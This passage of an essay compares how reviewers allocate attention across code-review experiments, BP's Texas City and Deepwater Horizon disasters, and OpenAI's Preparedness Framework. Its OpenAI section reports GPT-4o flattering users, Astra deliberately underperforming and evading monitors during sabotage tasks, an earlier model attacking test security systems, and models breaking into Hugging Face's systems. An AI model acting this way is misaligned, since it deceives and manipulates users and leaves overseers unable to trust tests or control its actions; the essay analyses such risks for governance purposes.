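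Of the participants who saw the discount file first, 34 of 56 (61%) found its bug, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) who saw it last. Fregnan and colleagues describe this as 64% lower odds, which means the chance of finding the bug fell by about two-fifths, not by 64%. Participants also found the shipping bug more often when its file came first (52% against 43%), but that difference was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore gives good evidence of an order effect for the discount bug but not for the shipping bug.

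Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Yet when the researchers asked whether a bug's position had influenced their chance of finding it, 73% said no for the discount bug and 76% for the shipping bug. Reviewers' own accounts of where their attention went may therefore be unreliable, which matters in fields where such accounts are the only evidence.

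The effect looks much smaller in the later history of real projects. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, studied 330,343 pull requests and checked whether the next change to each file was a bug fix. The next change was a bug fix for 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of those in thirtieth. The researchers call the association very weak, with a standardised difference of 0.044, where 0.2 conventionally counts as small. But their measure is crude, because it identifies bug fixes by words such as "fix" and "error" in programmers' notes and leaves out files that nobody changed again. It implies that reviewers missed a bug in more than half of the files, so it probably counts a good deal of ordinary upkeep as bug fixes.

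The number of files in a pull request had a clearer effect on comments. In the same study, each extra file cut the odds that any given file would receive a comment by about 8.7%. If that rate holds, ten extra files cut the odds by about 60%. Jordan's local authority committee similarly spent less time on each item as its agenda grew.

Fregnan and colleagues suggest that review tools could show the most problematic files first. This should help if someone can identify those files in advance, but some file must still come last. Two reviewers could read the list in opposite orders, although the experiment did not test this.

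### Telling reviewers what to look for

A reviewer can also miss a flaw because they are looking for something else. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 150 participants, most of them experienced developers, who reviewed code for registering users on a website. The code had two security flaws: it wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm that attackers can break.

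One group received no special instruction. A second was told to focus on security. A third got the same security instruction plus a realistic checklist of 22 questions, and a fourth got the instruction plus a short checklist of seven questions tailored to this code.

| Group in the experiment by Braz and colleagues | Found the logged password | Found the weak algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction (33 people) | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
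| Security instruction (41) | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instruction and 22-question checklist (35) | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instruction and tailored checklist (41) | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Across both flaws, the instruction raised the detection rate from 12% to 54%, about four and a half times as high. Braz and colleagues say that it made participants eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is also a ratio of odds.

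People more often missed the flaw that takes less knowledge to recognise. Anyone who follows the code can see why a password should not be in a log, while recognising MD5 as unsafe takes specialist knowledge. Yet without the instruction, only one person found the logged password, while seven found the unsafe algorithm. These numbers are small, but the reasons people gave fit them. The most common reason for missing the password was concentrating on something other than security. One person had been "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security". The most common reason for missing MD5 was lack of knowledge or experience.

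Instructing reviewers can redirect their attention, but it doesn't give them knowledge they lack. Most of the instructed participants who still missed MD5 and gave a reason said they did not know enough. Some participants with a checklist also knew too little, including one who considered the choice of algorithm during the review and judged it a good one.

Adding a checklist to the instruction made no statistically significant difference, even when every question was relevant. But the groups were small enough that the tailored list could have more than doubled the odds of finding the weak algorithm, or halved them, without the experiment detecting it. Everyone with a checklist had also received the instruction, so the study can't show how well a checklist works alone. A checklist might well work by reminding people to think about security, which the instruction had already done.

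Other evidence on checklists is mixed. Braz and colleagues cite one study of students in which checklists helped reviewers find more problems and halved false alarms, and three studies that found no significant difference between checklists and unguided reading. This is a little discouraging for ethics boards that hope a checklist will fix their omissions, though a board that forgets a question altogether may gain more from one than a reviewer who has just been told what to look for.

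An instruction to look for one kind of defect might also make reviewers miss other kinds. Braz and colleagues planted only security flaws, so their results can't rule this out. Fregnan and colleagues describe a related experiment in which Spadini and colleagues showed reviewers a comment pointing out one bug. Spadini and colleagues expected the reviewers to overlook other kinds of bugs, but they did not. Instead, the comment seemed to remind them of a kind of bug they did not usually look for. This is reassuring, but a single comment directs attention less strongly than an instruction to concentrate on one subject.

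### When AI writes most of the code

These experiments gave each reviewer one small task, but reviewers at work have a queue, and AI tools have made some queues much longer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed each month. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

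The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed near 50%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

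Applying those percentages to the larger volume suggests that the number of pull requests with a written human comment grew by about two-thirds, while the number that no human reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month but approved twice as many pull requests without comment. Such an approval may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, so these figures can't show exactly how much scrutiny fell.

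Reviewers did not seem to review AI-written code less carefully than other code. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size, AI-written ones were about as likely to get a human review and drew about 9% more human comments. The total volume of work strained reviewers. The study by He and colleagues does not report which kinds of change stopped getting human review, so it can't show whether people kept reviewing the hard cases or the easy ones. The researchers recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and set targets for the depth of review as well as for output.

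So far, the company has seen no obvious damage. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes after adopting AI, and those who submitted AI-written code were not disproportionately busy fixing bugs afterwards. But this is one company, and He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects, as well as code that is becoming harder to maintain. If the company's human reviewers resembled those in the earlier studies, about three-quarters of what they used to catch was maintainability problems, which could take years to noticeably slow work.

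## BP: injury rates watched, explosion risk missed

Neglected maintenance can take years to cause visible trouble in an oil refinery, as it can in software, but in a refinery it may cause an explosion. Public investigations of two disasters at the oil company BP show which dangers its managers were following beforehand. One disaster was at a refinery in Texas City, Texas, in March 2005, and the other was on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, in April 2010. Nobody measured how much meeting time managers gave each risk, but investigators obtained the managers' reports and the targets that determined their bonuses, and interviewed 370 people about Texas City alone.

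### Two kinds of safety

Engineers distinguish personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns accidents to individual workers, such as slips, falls and vehicle accidents (Oil & Gas Journal, *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*). Process safety means keeping hazardous material contained, so that it does not burn, explode or poison anyone.

Managers can track personal safety with a simple number that is updated often. In the United States, this is usually the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers per year. A refinery with 2,000 full-time workers and a rate of one has about 20 cases a year. Its managers can compare that rate with those at other sites and see fairly soon whether personal safety is improving.

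Explosions are too rare to track by their yearly rate. Suppose one plant averages a major explosion every 30 years and another every 300 years. The first has no major explosion in about 97% of years and the second in about 99.7%, so one year without an explosion hardly helps a manager tell which kind of plant they run.

Managers therefore need indirect and more technical signs. Leading indicators show whether people are doing the work that prevents accidents, such as inspecting equipment on time. Lagging indicators count what has already gone wrong, such as leaks and near misses. Personal safety also has both kinds. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2012), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, lists injury rates as a lagging indicator and timely refresher training as a leading one. So a company can adopt leading indicators and still not be watching for explosions.

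### The explosion at Texas City

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reconstructs the events of 23 March 2005. Operators were restarting a 170-foot tower after maintenance, and for more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid in without letting any out. At 1:04 p.m. the tower held 158 feet of liquid, but the control system showed 7.9 feet.

The liquid overflowed into a pipe, and the pressure opened three relief valves, which sent the liquid to a drum. The drum's stack, a 1950s design, was open to the air instead of connected to a flare that could burn off the vapour. Liquid shot out of the stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 contractors in and around temporary trailers and injured another 180 people. BP had placed the closest trailer 121 feet from the drum.

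In the previous five years, liquid had already risen above the range of the tower's gauge in more than three-quarters of startups. There had also been eight serious releases of flammable material from the stack, and the refinery had investigated only two of them as safety incidents.

### What managers and directors saw

BP's safety policy required the head of each refinery to report every year to the group chief executive. In practice, the staff of the vice-president for refining combined the reports, and other managers condensed the result for the chief executive. A committee of the board of directors received a further summary. The policy required figures on deaths, injuries and days away from work. It also required figures on spills and chemical releases, but with thresholds chosen for environmental purposes, and it did not require explicit process-safety indicators.

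Three major accidents at Texas City in 2004 killed three people. The chief executive received a report on refining for that year that described "real advancements" in safety performance and omitted the accidents and deaths. The directors' summary also omitted the accidents.

Some senior executives did know. In October 2004, the head of the refinery showed the chief executive of BP's refining and marketing business a presentation that included photographs of the dead. It described the problem mainly as workers breaking rules and tolerating risk. Yet the refinery's head had concluded that nobody broke the work rules in one of the accidents, in which hot water and steam burned three workers, two of them fatally.

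In July 2004, the refinery reported its "best ever" injury rate. Six days before the explosion, the refinery's head told supervisors that safety performance so far in 2005 "may be the best ever". BP's injury rate counted a death as one injury, the same as a cut that needed stitches.

According to BP's vice-president for health, safety and environment in refining, executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not, because injury rates had improved. The Baker Panel (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007), chaired by former Secretary of State James Baker, found the same mistake across BP's five American refineries. It concluded that BP had taken better injury rates as a sign of acceptable process safety, the journalist Uchenna Izundu reported.

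### Warnings that came with numbers

BP had evidence about process safety. A 2002 study of the refinery, which BP's London executives saw, warned of a possible major accident, citing more than 80 releases of flammable oil and gas products in 2000 and 2001. It called for $235 million in extra maintenance spending. It also described the site's personal safety as excellent, so BP had a written record of the difference between personal and process safety nearly three years before the explosion.

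In August 2004, the refinery's process-safety manager told other managers that the site had had $136 million in process-safety losses so far that year, over 90% of the total for all BP's refineries. The manager said process safety was easy to ignore because serious accidents were infrequent. Hazardous material escaped its equipment 399 times in 2002 and 607 times in 2004.

Leaks are as easy to track as injuries, and BP counted both, so a preference for measurable risks explains only part of its neglect of explosion risk. Of the two counts, only injuries affected managers' pay. The refinery's bonus scheme gave cost measures 50% of the weight and safety 10%, and in 2003–2004 its only safety measure was the injury rate. BP raised the site's bonuses despite the three deaths in 2004.

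The head of the refinery, who wanted to know the "brutal facts", commissioned a survey from a consultancy called Telos, which questioned 1,080 employees, interviewed 112 and delivered its report in January 2005. Workers thought managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about catastrophe. The consultants explained that injuries counted against managers during their own time in the job, while the consequences of neglected equipment might fall on a successor. The refinery's safety plan of 15 March included a warning that someone would probably be killed at the site in the next 12 to 18 months.

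These warnings were specific and repeated, and they concerned the same worn equipment and poor training that contributed to the explosion. That matters because a large refinery generates many warnings that come to nothing, and warnings always look clearer after an accident.

### The visit to the Deepwater Horizon

On the day of the Texas City explosion, contractors there had just returned from a lunch celebrating their low injury rate. Insurance Journal (2012) reports that a federal investigator saw an "eerie resemblance" to events on the Deepwater Horizon five years later. On 20 April 2010, two managers from BP and two from Transocean, which owned the rig, flew out to tour it, partly to congratulate the crew on its safety record. The rig had gone seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work.

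In *Management Walk-Arounds*, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins used testimony from the official inquiry to work out what the visitors paid attention to. They arrived about seven hours before oil and gas burst out of the well, and a main purpose of their tour was to stress safety. Future Media Training's *Process Safety v Personal Safety*, a talk about the visit, describes their questions. One manager asked whether the rig had a trip hazard found on another rig. The visitors also asked about hand injuries, the subject of campaigns at both companies. They did not ask the drillers how they were controlling the risk of a blowout.

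During the visit, the crew was testing whether the well was sealed. They reduced the pressure holding back the oil and gas, then checked whether fluid flowed or pressure built up. The readings from two pipes leading to the well differed, probably because a thick fluid had plugged one of them. The crew decided the well had passed and carried on, and the blowout that followed killed 11 people.

Hopkins argues that the visitors would almost certainly have recognised the signs of danger and stopped work if they had concentrated on the well. All four had been drilling engineers or rig managers, so they understood the subject. But "almost certainly" may be too strong, because experienced drillers had looked at the same readings and explained them away. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) attributes part of this to confirmation bias, the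 tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes. The visitors might have accepted the crew's explanation too. Still, asking about the test would have taken only a few minutes and might have exposed the disagreement.

Drilling crews also take frequent process-safety measurements. They compare the fluid they pump into a well with the fluid that returns, because an imbalance can warn that oil or gas is entering. Hopkins (2011) argues in *The Failure of Monitoring Prior to Blowout* that neither BP nor Transocean was serious about making this early warning work. Oil or gas had entered the same well a month before the blowout, and the crew took about half an hour to notice.

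### Were costs or divided responsibility to blame?

Cost cutting could explain much of what happened at Texas City even if no one had misread the injury rates. The refinery's owners, first Amoco and then BP, cut its capital spending by 84% between 1992 and 2000. In 2002, BP's engineers proposed connecting the stack to a flare, but the company chose a cheaper option. In late 2004, executives ordered a further 25% budget cut, and the refinery's head won back less than half of it.

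Tight budgets may explain why managers cared so much about personal safety. In July 2004, the refinery's managers presented a strategy of relying on people and procedures rather than new equipment where possible. They acknowledged that this would save capital but leave less room for human error. Teaching workers to follow rules costs less than replacing old pipes, so managers who can't afford new pipes have a reason to see accidents as a problem of behaviour.

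But cost does not explain why executives took the falling injury rate as a reason not to intervene. The government's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which had no profit motive, made a similar mistake by directing its inspections towards sites with high injury rates. According to the Oil & Gas Journal, OSHA carried out only one planned process-safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, although the refinery had fatal accidents from 1985 to 2005. After the explosion, OSHA found 301 serious violations there. Its enforcement director told a newspaper, in remarks reported by CBS News, that the agency had tried hard to send its resources where they were needed. OSHA also had few inspectors trained for complex process-safety inspections, so it too had practical reasons to rely on injury rates.

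Divided responsibility is another plausible cause. Amoco had a central process-safety group that reported to a senior vice-president. After the 1999 merger, BP broke up the group and gave most of its work to individual businesses. The refinery also had nine managers between 1997 and the Baker Panel's report. The panel concluded that BP was left with "a number of weak process safety voices" that could not influence the company's strategy.

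This helps explain why nobody forced BP to repair the refinery. It does less to explain why injuries got more attention than explosion risk, because injury figures passed through the same divided organisation and still reached London easily. Injury rates are easy to compare and combine across sites, but somebody has to explain why a particular thin pipe matters. Similarly, BP and Transocean divided responsibility for the well and the rig, but managers from both companies flew in together and shared an interest in hand injuries.

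The three factors probably reinforced one another. Cuts made the equipment more dangerous, falling injury rates made the cuts look harmless, and the people who understood the danger had too little authority to reverse them.

### New indicators and an outside monitor

The Baker Panel made ten recommendations. It asked BP to develop leading and lagging indicators for process safety. It also asked for an independent monitor to report to the directors for five years, CBS News reported, and wanted the directors to publish information about BP's process-safety performance, according to Processing Magazine's *BP Acts on Advice of Safety Review Panel*. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board called for BP to appoint a director with expertise in process safety, since none of its directors had a background in it or in running refineries.

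The Chemical Safety Board also asked the American Petroleum Institute, an industry association, and the United Steelworkers union to develop a standard set of indicators. The institute published Recommended Practice 754 for refineries and petrochemical plants in April 2010. It sorts indicators into four tiers. Applied to Texas City, they would look roughly like this:

| Tier | What the company tracks | Example from Texas City |
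|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases of hazardous material with the most serious consequences | The explosion of March 2005 |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | Smaller leaks among the 607 in 2004 |
| 3 | Occasions when a process goes outside safe limits or puts demands on a safety system | Startups in which liquid rose above the gauge's range |
| 4 | Whether staff carry out the work that keeps safety systems reliable | Overdue inspections and repairs |

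The first two tiers have common definitions, so companies can publish the figures and compare them. The lower tiers give earlier warning but depend more on how each site works, so directors find them harder to compare. Directors who see only the first two tiers could therefore miss a plant that is getting more dangerous but has not yet had a serious leak.

By 2012, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board saw "some significant progress" in refineries' use of indicators. This is evidence that companies adopted them, but not that accidents became less likely. In the offshore industry, the board found that BP, Transocean, trade associations and the regulator had not effectively learned from Texas City.

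The blowout is poor evidence that process-safety indicators don't work, because BP had barely started using them in drilling. According to the Chemical Safety Board's 2016 investigation, BP had designed a stronger risk-management system after Texas City but had been slow to introduce it in the part of the company drilling the well. Individual staff performance plans still lacked process-safety measures. In 2008, BP had also considered dividing responsibility for specific safety barriers with its drilling contractors in the Gulf, but it did not go ahead.

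The independent monitor was also unlikely to catch this, because the panel wanted the monitor to follow BP's progress on the panel's recommendations, which concerned American refineries. The blowout happened within the five years the panel had in mind, but in a different part of the company. This is a serious weakness in a remedy designed around the last accident, though it does not show that the monitor did a bad job at the refineries.

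After the blowout, BP said it had taken concrete steps to improve safety and risk management throughout its operations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012). BP officials also told U.S. Chemical Safety Board investigators that they were working on offshore indicators. Transocean responded to the same criticism by welcoming the investigators' recognition of its commitment to personal safety.

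Accidents also continued at the refineries. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) connects the Texas City explosion with a later fatal fire at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio, one of the five refineries the Baker Panel had examined. One fire can't show whether the reforms reduced the risk there, just as one year without an accident can't show that a plant is safe.

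Texas City's record before the explosion gives better evidence on whether rewarding process safety changes behaviour. The refinery tracked the share of process-safety repairs and other corrective actions its staff completed, and aimed for 90%. The rate fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the process-safety manager pointed out that it had fallen since BP removed it from the bonus formula in 2003. BP was also pressing the refinery to cut spending in those years, so the bonus change may not explain the whole drop.

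Restoring the bonus might have raised the completion rate without making the refinery much safer. Staff habitually completed safety paperwork without doing the work. They ticked off a safety analysis of where to put the trailers without seriously analysing the hazards, and they certified an outdated startup procedure as current. A completion rate based on such forms could be high even at a dangerous refinery, so somebody independent would have to check the equipment as well as the forms.

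## OpenAI: formal review of the risks that can be measured

Like BP, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has chosen which measurements require it to act, and it has published its choice. Its policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets thresholds for three kinds of dangerous ability. If a model crosses one, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. OpenAI researches other risks or covers them in separate policies.

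OpenAI promises to document the reports its Safety Advisory Group receives, along with the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary, but the framework doesn't give outsiders that right.

### From test scores to a decision

The group's review of a new model starts with a Capabilities Report. Before release, OpenAI runs a set of automated tests on every model the framework covers. For each test, staff decide beforehand what score would suggest that a model has reached a capability threshold. The report contains the results and any observations that affect how to interpret them, so a tester's unease could reach the group, but mainly as a comment on the results.

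The group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards, conclude that it has not and recommend nothing further, or ask for a "deep dive". A deep dive might include experts trying to draw out dangerous behaviour, laboratory studies or tests by outside assessors. The group does not have to follow the test scores and can also consider how sound the tests were.

For a model that has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways severe harm could occur, matches each to a safeguard, presents evidence on how well the safeguards work, and estimates the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones or a more limited release. It is supposed to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

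Under Appendix B of the framework, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also act without the group's participation, so members cannot block a release by delaying their recommendation. Leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who settles disagreements within the group. Short terms bring in fresh views, but members who want another term depend on the leaders they may have to oppose.

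The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above leadership. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model* reports that OpenAI created it in May 2024 to advise the full board on important safety decisions. Under Appendix B, the committee can review decisions and require reports from leadership, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. This check works only if directors learn that something is wrong. BP's directors read a summary of a summary, which left out three deaths. OpenAI's directors can ask for more detail, but they have to know what to ask about.

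Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that the policy does not commit OpenAI to any particular protective practice. Leadership's power to accept remaining risks supports their argument. But the framework at least means that leadership must overrule a documented recommendation, or decide without one, if it wants to depart from the review process, and the board can ask why.

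It is also disputed whether the team that produces the evidence still exists. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, established a dedicated Preparedness team, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded this team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

### Five conditions for tracking a risk

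OpenAI gives a risk its closest formal attention, as a "tracked category", only if the risk meets five conditions:

- It is plausible, meaning that someone can describe how AI would lead to the harm.
- It is measurable, meaning that OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for harm.
- It is severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
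- It is net new, meaning that people could not already cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
- It is instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to put it right.

"Research categories" are abilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet these conditions. The table shows how OpenAI sorted the main risks in April 2025.

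| Ability | Status | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Helping to make biological or chemical weapons | Tracked | Meets the five conditions |
| Carrying out or assisting cyberattacks | Tracked | Meets the five conditions |
| Speeding up AI research, including the model's own improvement | Tracked | Could cause rapid, hard-to-track gains in ability; has its own tests |
| Acting for long periods without human direction | Research | Account of the threat is not mature enough |
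| Surviving, copying itself and gaining resources | Research | Account of the threat is not mature enough |
| Deliberately underperforming in tests ("sandbagging") | Research | Needs more work, or matters mainly because it could weaken safeguards against tracked risks |
| Undermining safeguards | Research | Same as for sandbagging |
| Helping to make nuclear or radiological weapons | Research | Full study requires classified information |
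| Persuasion | Outside the framework | Does not meet the definition of severe harm; needs action across society |

OpenAI openly ties its scrutiny of a risk to the state of the evidence. The first version of the framework tracked model autonomy as a single category. The second version split that category and kept only self-improvement as a tracked category, partly because self-improvement had separate tests. OpenAI explained that the threats from long-range autonomy and self-replication were not yet understood well enough to receive "the scrutiny of Tracked Categories", without arguing that they had become less dangerous.

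OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to the research list for a different reason. Detailed knowledge of how to build them is classified, so OpenAI can't fully test whether a model would help someone do it. OpenAI also cites physical barriers, such as the difficulty of obtaining the material for a bomb, which make the harm less likely.

OpenAI requires a risk to be severe as well as measurable. Its 2023 framework had a threshold for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped it on the grounds that the harm was not severe in the required sense. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing because OpenAI had earlier defined critical persuasive ability as the ability to convince almost anyone to act on a belief. A model with that ability might well contribute to severe harm, so it is odd that OpenAI did not even make persuasion a research category.

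OpenAI still promises to develop tests and a clearer account of the threat for research categories, and the Safety Advisory Group receives the results of periodic reviews. Abilities in these categories can also affect how the group assesses a tracked risk. If a model sandbags, for example, OpenAI may assume that its true score is at the high end of what is possible. This approach should stop a model from hiding dangerous skill in biology, but it treats deception mostly as a source of error in other tests. A model that deceives its testers might be dangerous even if its true biology score were known.

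### Why require a measurement at all?

OpenAI wants measurable thresholds because staff need to know when a model has become dangerous enough to require stronger protection. It also releases models often, and automated tests can keep up better than long expert studies can. OpenAI sets a high bar for severity so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, which would be harder if the framework covered every concern.

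Reviewers who report measurements can also be harder to overrule than reviewers who report only a bad feeling. If the Safety Advisory Group reports that a model crossed a threshold agreed a year earlier, executives who want to release the model have to explain why the threshold no longer matters.

How well a risk can be measured has little to do with how large it is, but under the framework, OpenAI responds to uncertainty differently depending on whether it tracks the risk. When OpenAI is unsure whether a model has crossed the threshold for a tracked risk, it may assume that it has. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document written to meet new AI laws, notes that the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. When OpenAI can't measure a risk well enough to track it, there is no threshold to apply. Uncertainty about a tracked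 risk can therefore delay a release, while much deeper uncertainty about an untracked risk leads to more research.

OpenAI could reduce this imbalance by setting a deadline by which each research category must either have a usable test or go to the group for a decision based on expert judgement. The 2025 framework commits OpenAI to periodic reviews of research categories but sets no such deadline.

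### Astra and a very technical threshold

OpenAI has built much of its formal review process around cyberattacks and biological weapons. Under the law of triviality, these risks should get little scrutiny, because few people can follow the details. The company's biology tests cover five stages of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to release, and include questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. In June 2025, as its models approached the framework's "High" threshold for biology, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards and more testing.

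In cybersecurity, a model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for a forthcoming model, Astra.

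Over the next few weeks, OpenAI ran more evaluations, described in its *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. But Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so staff built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws.

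Experts also tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra built an attack that let it run commands on a computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the Critical level.

The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Because of the designation, OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet new security controls and let the rest continue. It also paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It released the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra, with restricted access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

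This is good evidence that a subject can get close scrutiny at OpenAI even if it is difficult. It is weaker evidence about the Safety Advisory Group, because the announcements describe the work of the whole company. Everyone also had an unusually strong reason to pay attention to cybersecurity that summer, because in July other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

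Parkinson could still reply that tests make a hard subject easy to discuss. A director who has never heard of a browser exploit can understand that a model broke into a well-protected computer. If that is right, Astra's case is consistent with reviewers favouring either what they understand or what they can measure. A risk that everybody understands but nobody has measured would be a better case for telling the two explanations apart.

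### The update that flattered people

Sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users, is such a risk. On 25 April 2025, ten days after publishing the new framework, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

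Before the launch, OpenAI's test results and trials with users looked favourable. Some expert testers thought the model seemed "slightly off", but no launch test measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway and later admitted the release was a mistake.

The model's flattery may have contributed to the favourable numbers. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed its overreliance on short-term feedback, such as users clicking a thumbs-up button. People often enjoy hearing that they are right, so a flattering model can earn more approval. Approval ratings may therefore mislead reviewers even more than BP's injury rate did, because they can rise as the problem gets worse.

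OpenAI gave good numbers more weight than the testers' impressions, even though flattery was easy to understand and anyone could have tried the model and offered an opinion. This supports the idea that people favour measurable evidence, and counts against the idea that they simply favour easy subjects (the bicycle-shed effect). It does not look like a hidden profile either, because the testers had shared their unease before the launch.

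The case has limits as evidence. Testers who called the model "slightly off" did not name a danger, and a warning that it encouraged rash decisions might have been more persuasive. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to believe favourable results about a product people seemed to like. The case can't separate the effect of measurement from the effect of rules, because OpenAI's launch process neither measured sycophancy nor required anybody to assess it.

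The decision may not have involved the Safety Advisory Group. The framework covers incremental updates that bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability, and a model can become more flattering without becoming more capable. The case is therefore better evidence about OpenAI's wider launch decisions than about its safety review board.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence came from testers' judgement and the numbers looked good. The new tests help with sycophancy, but giving weight to human judgement could also help with problems nobody has thought to measure. That rule is harder to enforce, because a team can always decide that a vague complaint is not serious enough.

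The company also changed its view of what safety work should include. People had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI admitted "wasn't a primary focus" at the time, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*. With about 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, even a small tendency to encourage bad decisions could affect many lives. But the harm would probably be spread across separate conversations, so a framework designed for sudden or irreversible catastrophes is poorly suited to it.

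### When the law adds a risk to the list

New laws can require a company to address a risk it has no good way to test. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet requirements in California and the European Union. A copy from May 2026 covers risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a much lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework sets for severe harm. The Frontier Governance Framework's four categories are cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can't reliably direct, change or shut down a model.

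Harmful manipulation includes influence operations and election interference, which overlap with the persuasion risks that OpenAI dropped from its own framework a year earlier. OpenAI probably brought the subject back because of the legal requirements, but it does not treat manipulation the same way as cyberattacks. The document describes three levels of ability for cyberattacks and calls them "measurable thresholds" for making decisions. It describes no levels for manipulation, calls the approach exploratory, and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

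OpenAI may be right to use monitoring for influence campaigns, because a campaign depends on who is using the model, how many accounts they have and whom they are trying to reach, and a test before release can't capture much of that. But monitoring detects manipulation after somebody has attempted it, while a threshold can stop a model's release.

Loss of control falls between the two. OpenAI describes three levels for it but says they remain exploratory except where they concern AI self-improvement. A model at the second level can reliably avoid detection across various kinds of tests, including when monitors read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. At the third level, monitoring can't reliably rule out that the model is evading human control.

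OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when Astra came out, reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When staff instructed Astra to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. The overview gives Astra a level for cybersecurity but none for loss of control.

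OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which people told the model to hide, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but less so when a model has also become better at avoiding detection.

Another result depends less on reading the model's reasoning. OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Astra may have behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested, though nothing in OpenAI's account suggests this.

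OpenAI designed these hacking tests after alarm over the Hugging Face breach drew attention to the risk. Attention to a risk can therefore come before a way to measure it. A review board that waits for mature tests before it considers a risk may not consider it until after an accident.

The Frontier Governance Framework therefore suggests that a law can put a risk on the list for review, but the risk may get a less demanding assessment if nobody knows how to test for it. Similarly, medical ethics boards raised some required topics much more often than others. The comparison is rough, because the framework records what OpenAI is willing to promise regulators. A company has good legal reasons to avoid firm promises about things it can't measure, even if its staff spend a lot of time on them.

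### What happened to the rewrite?

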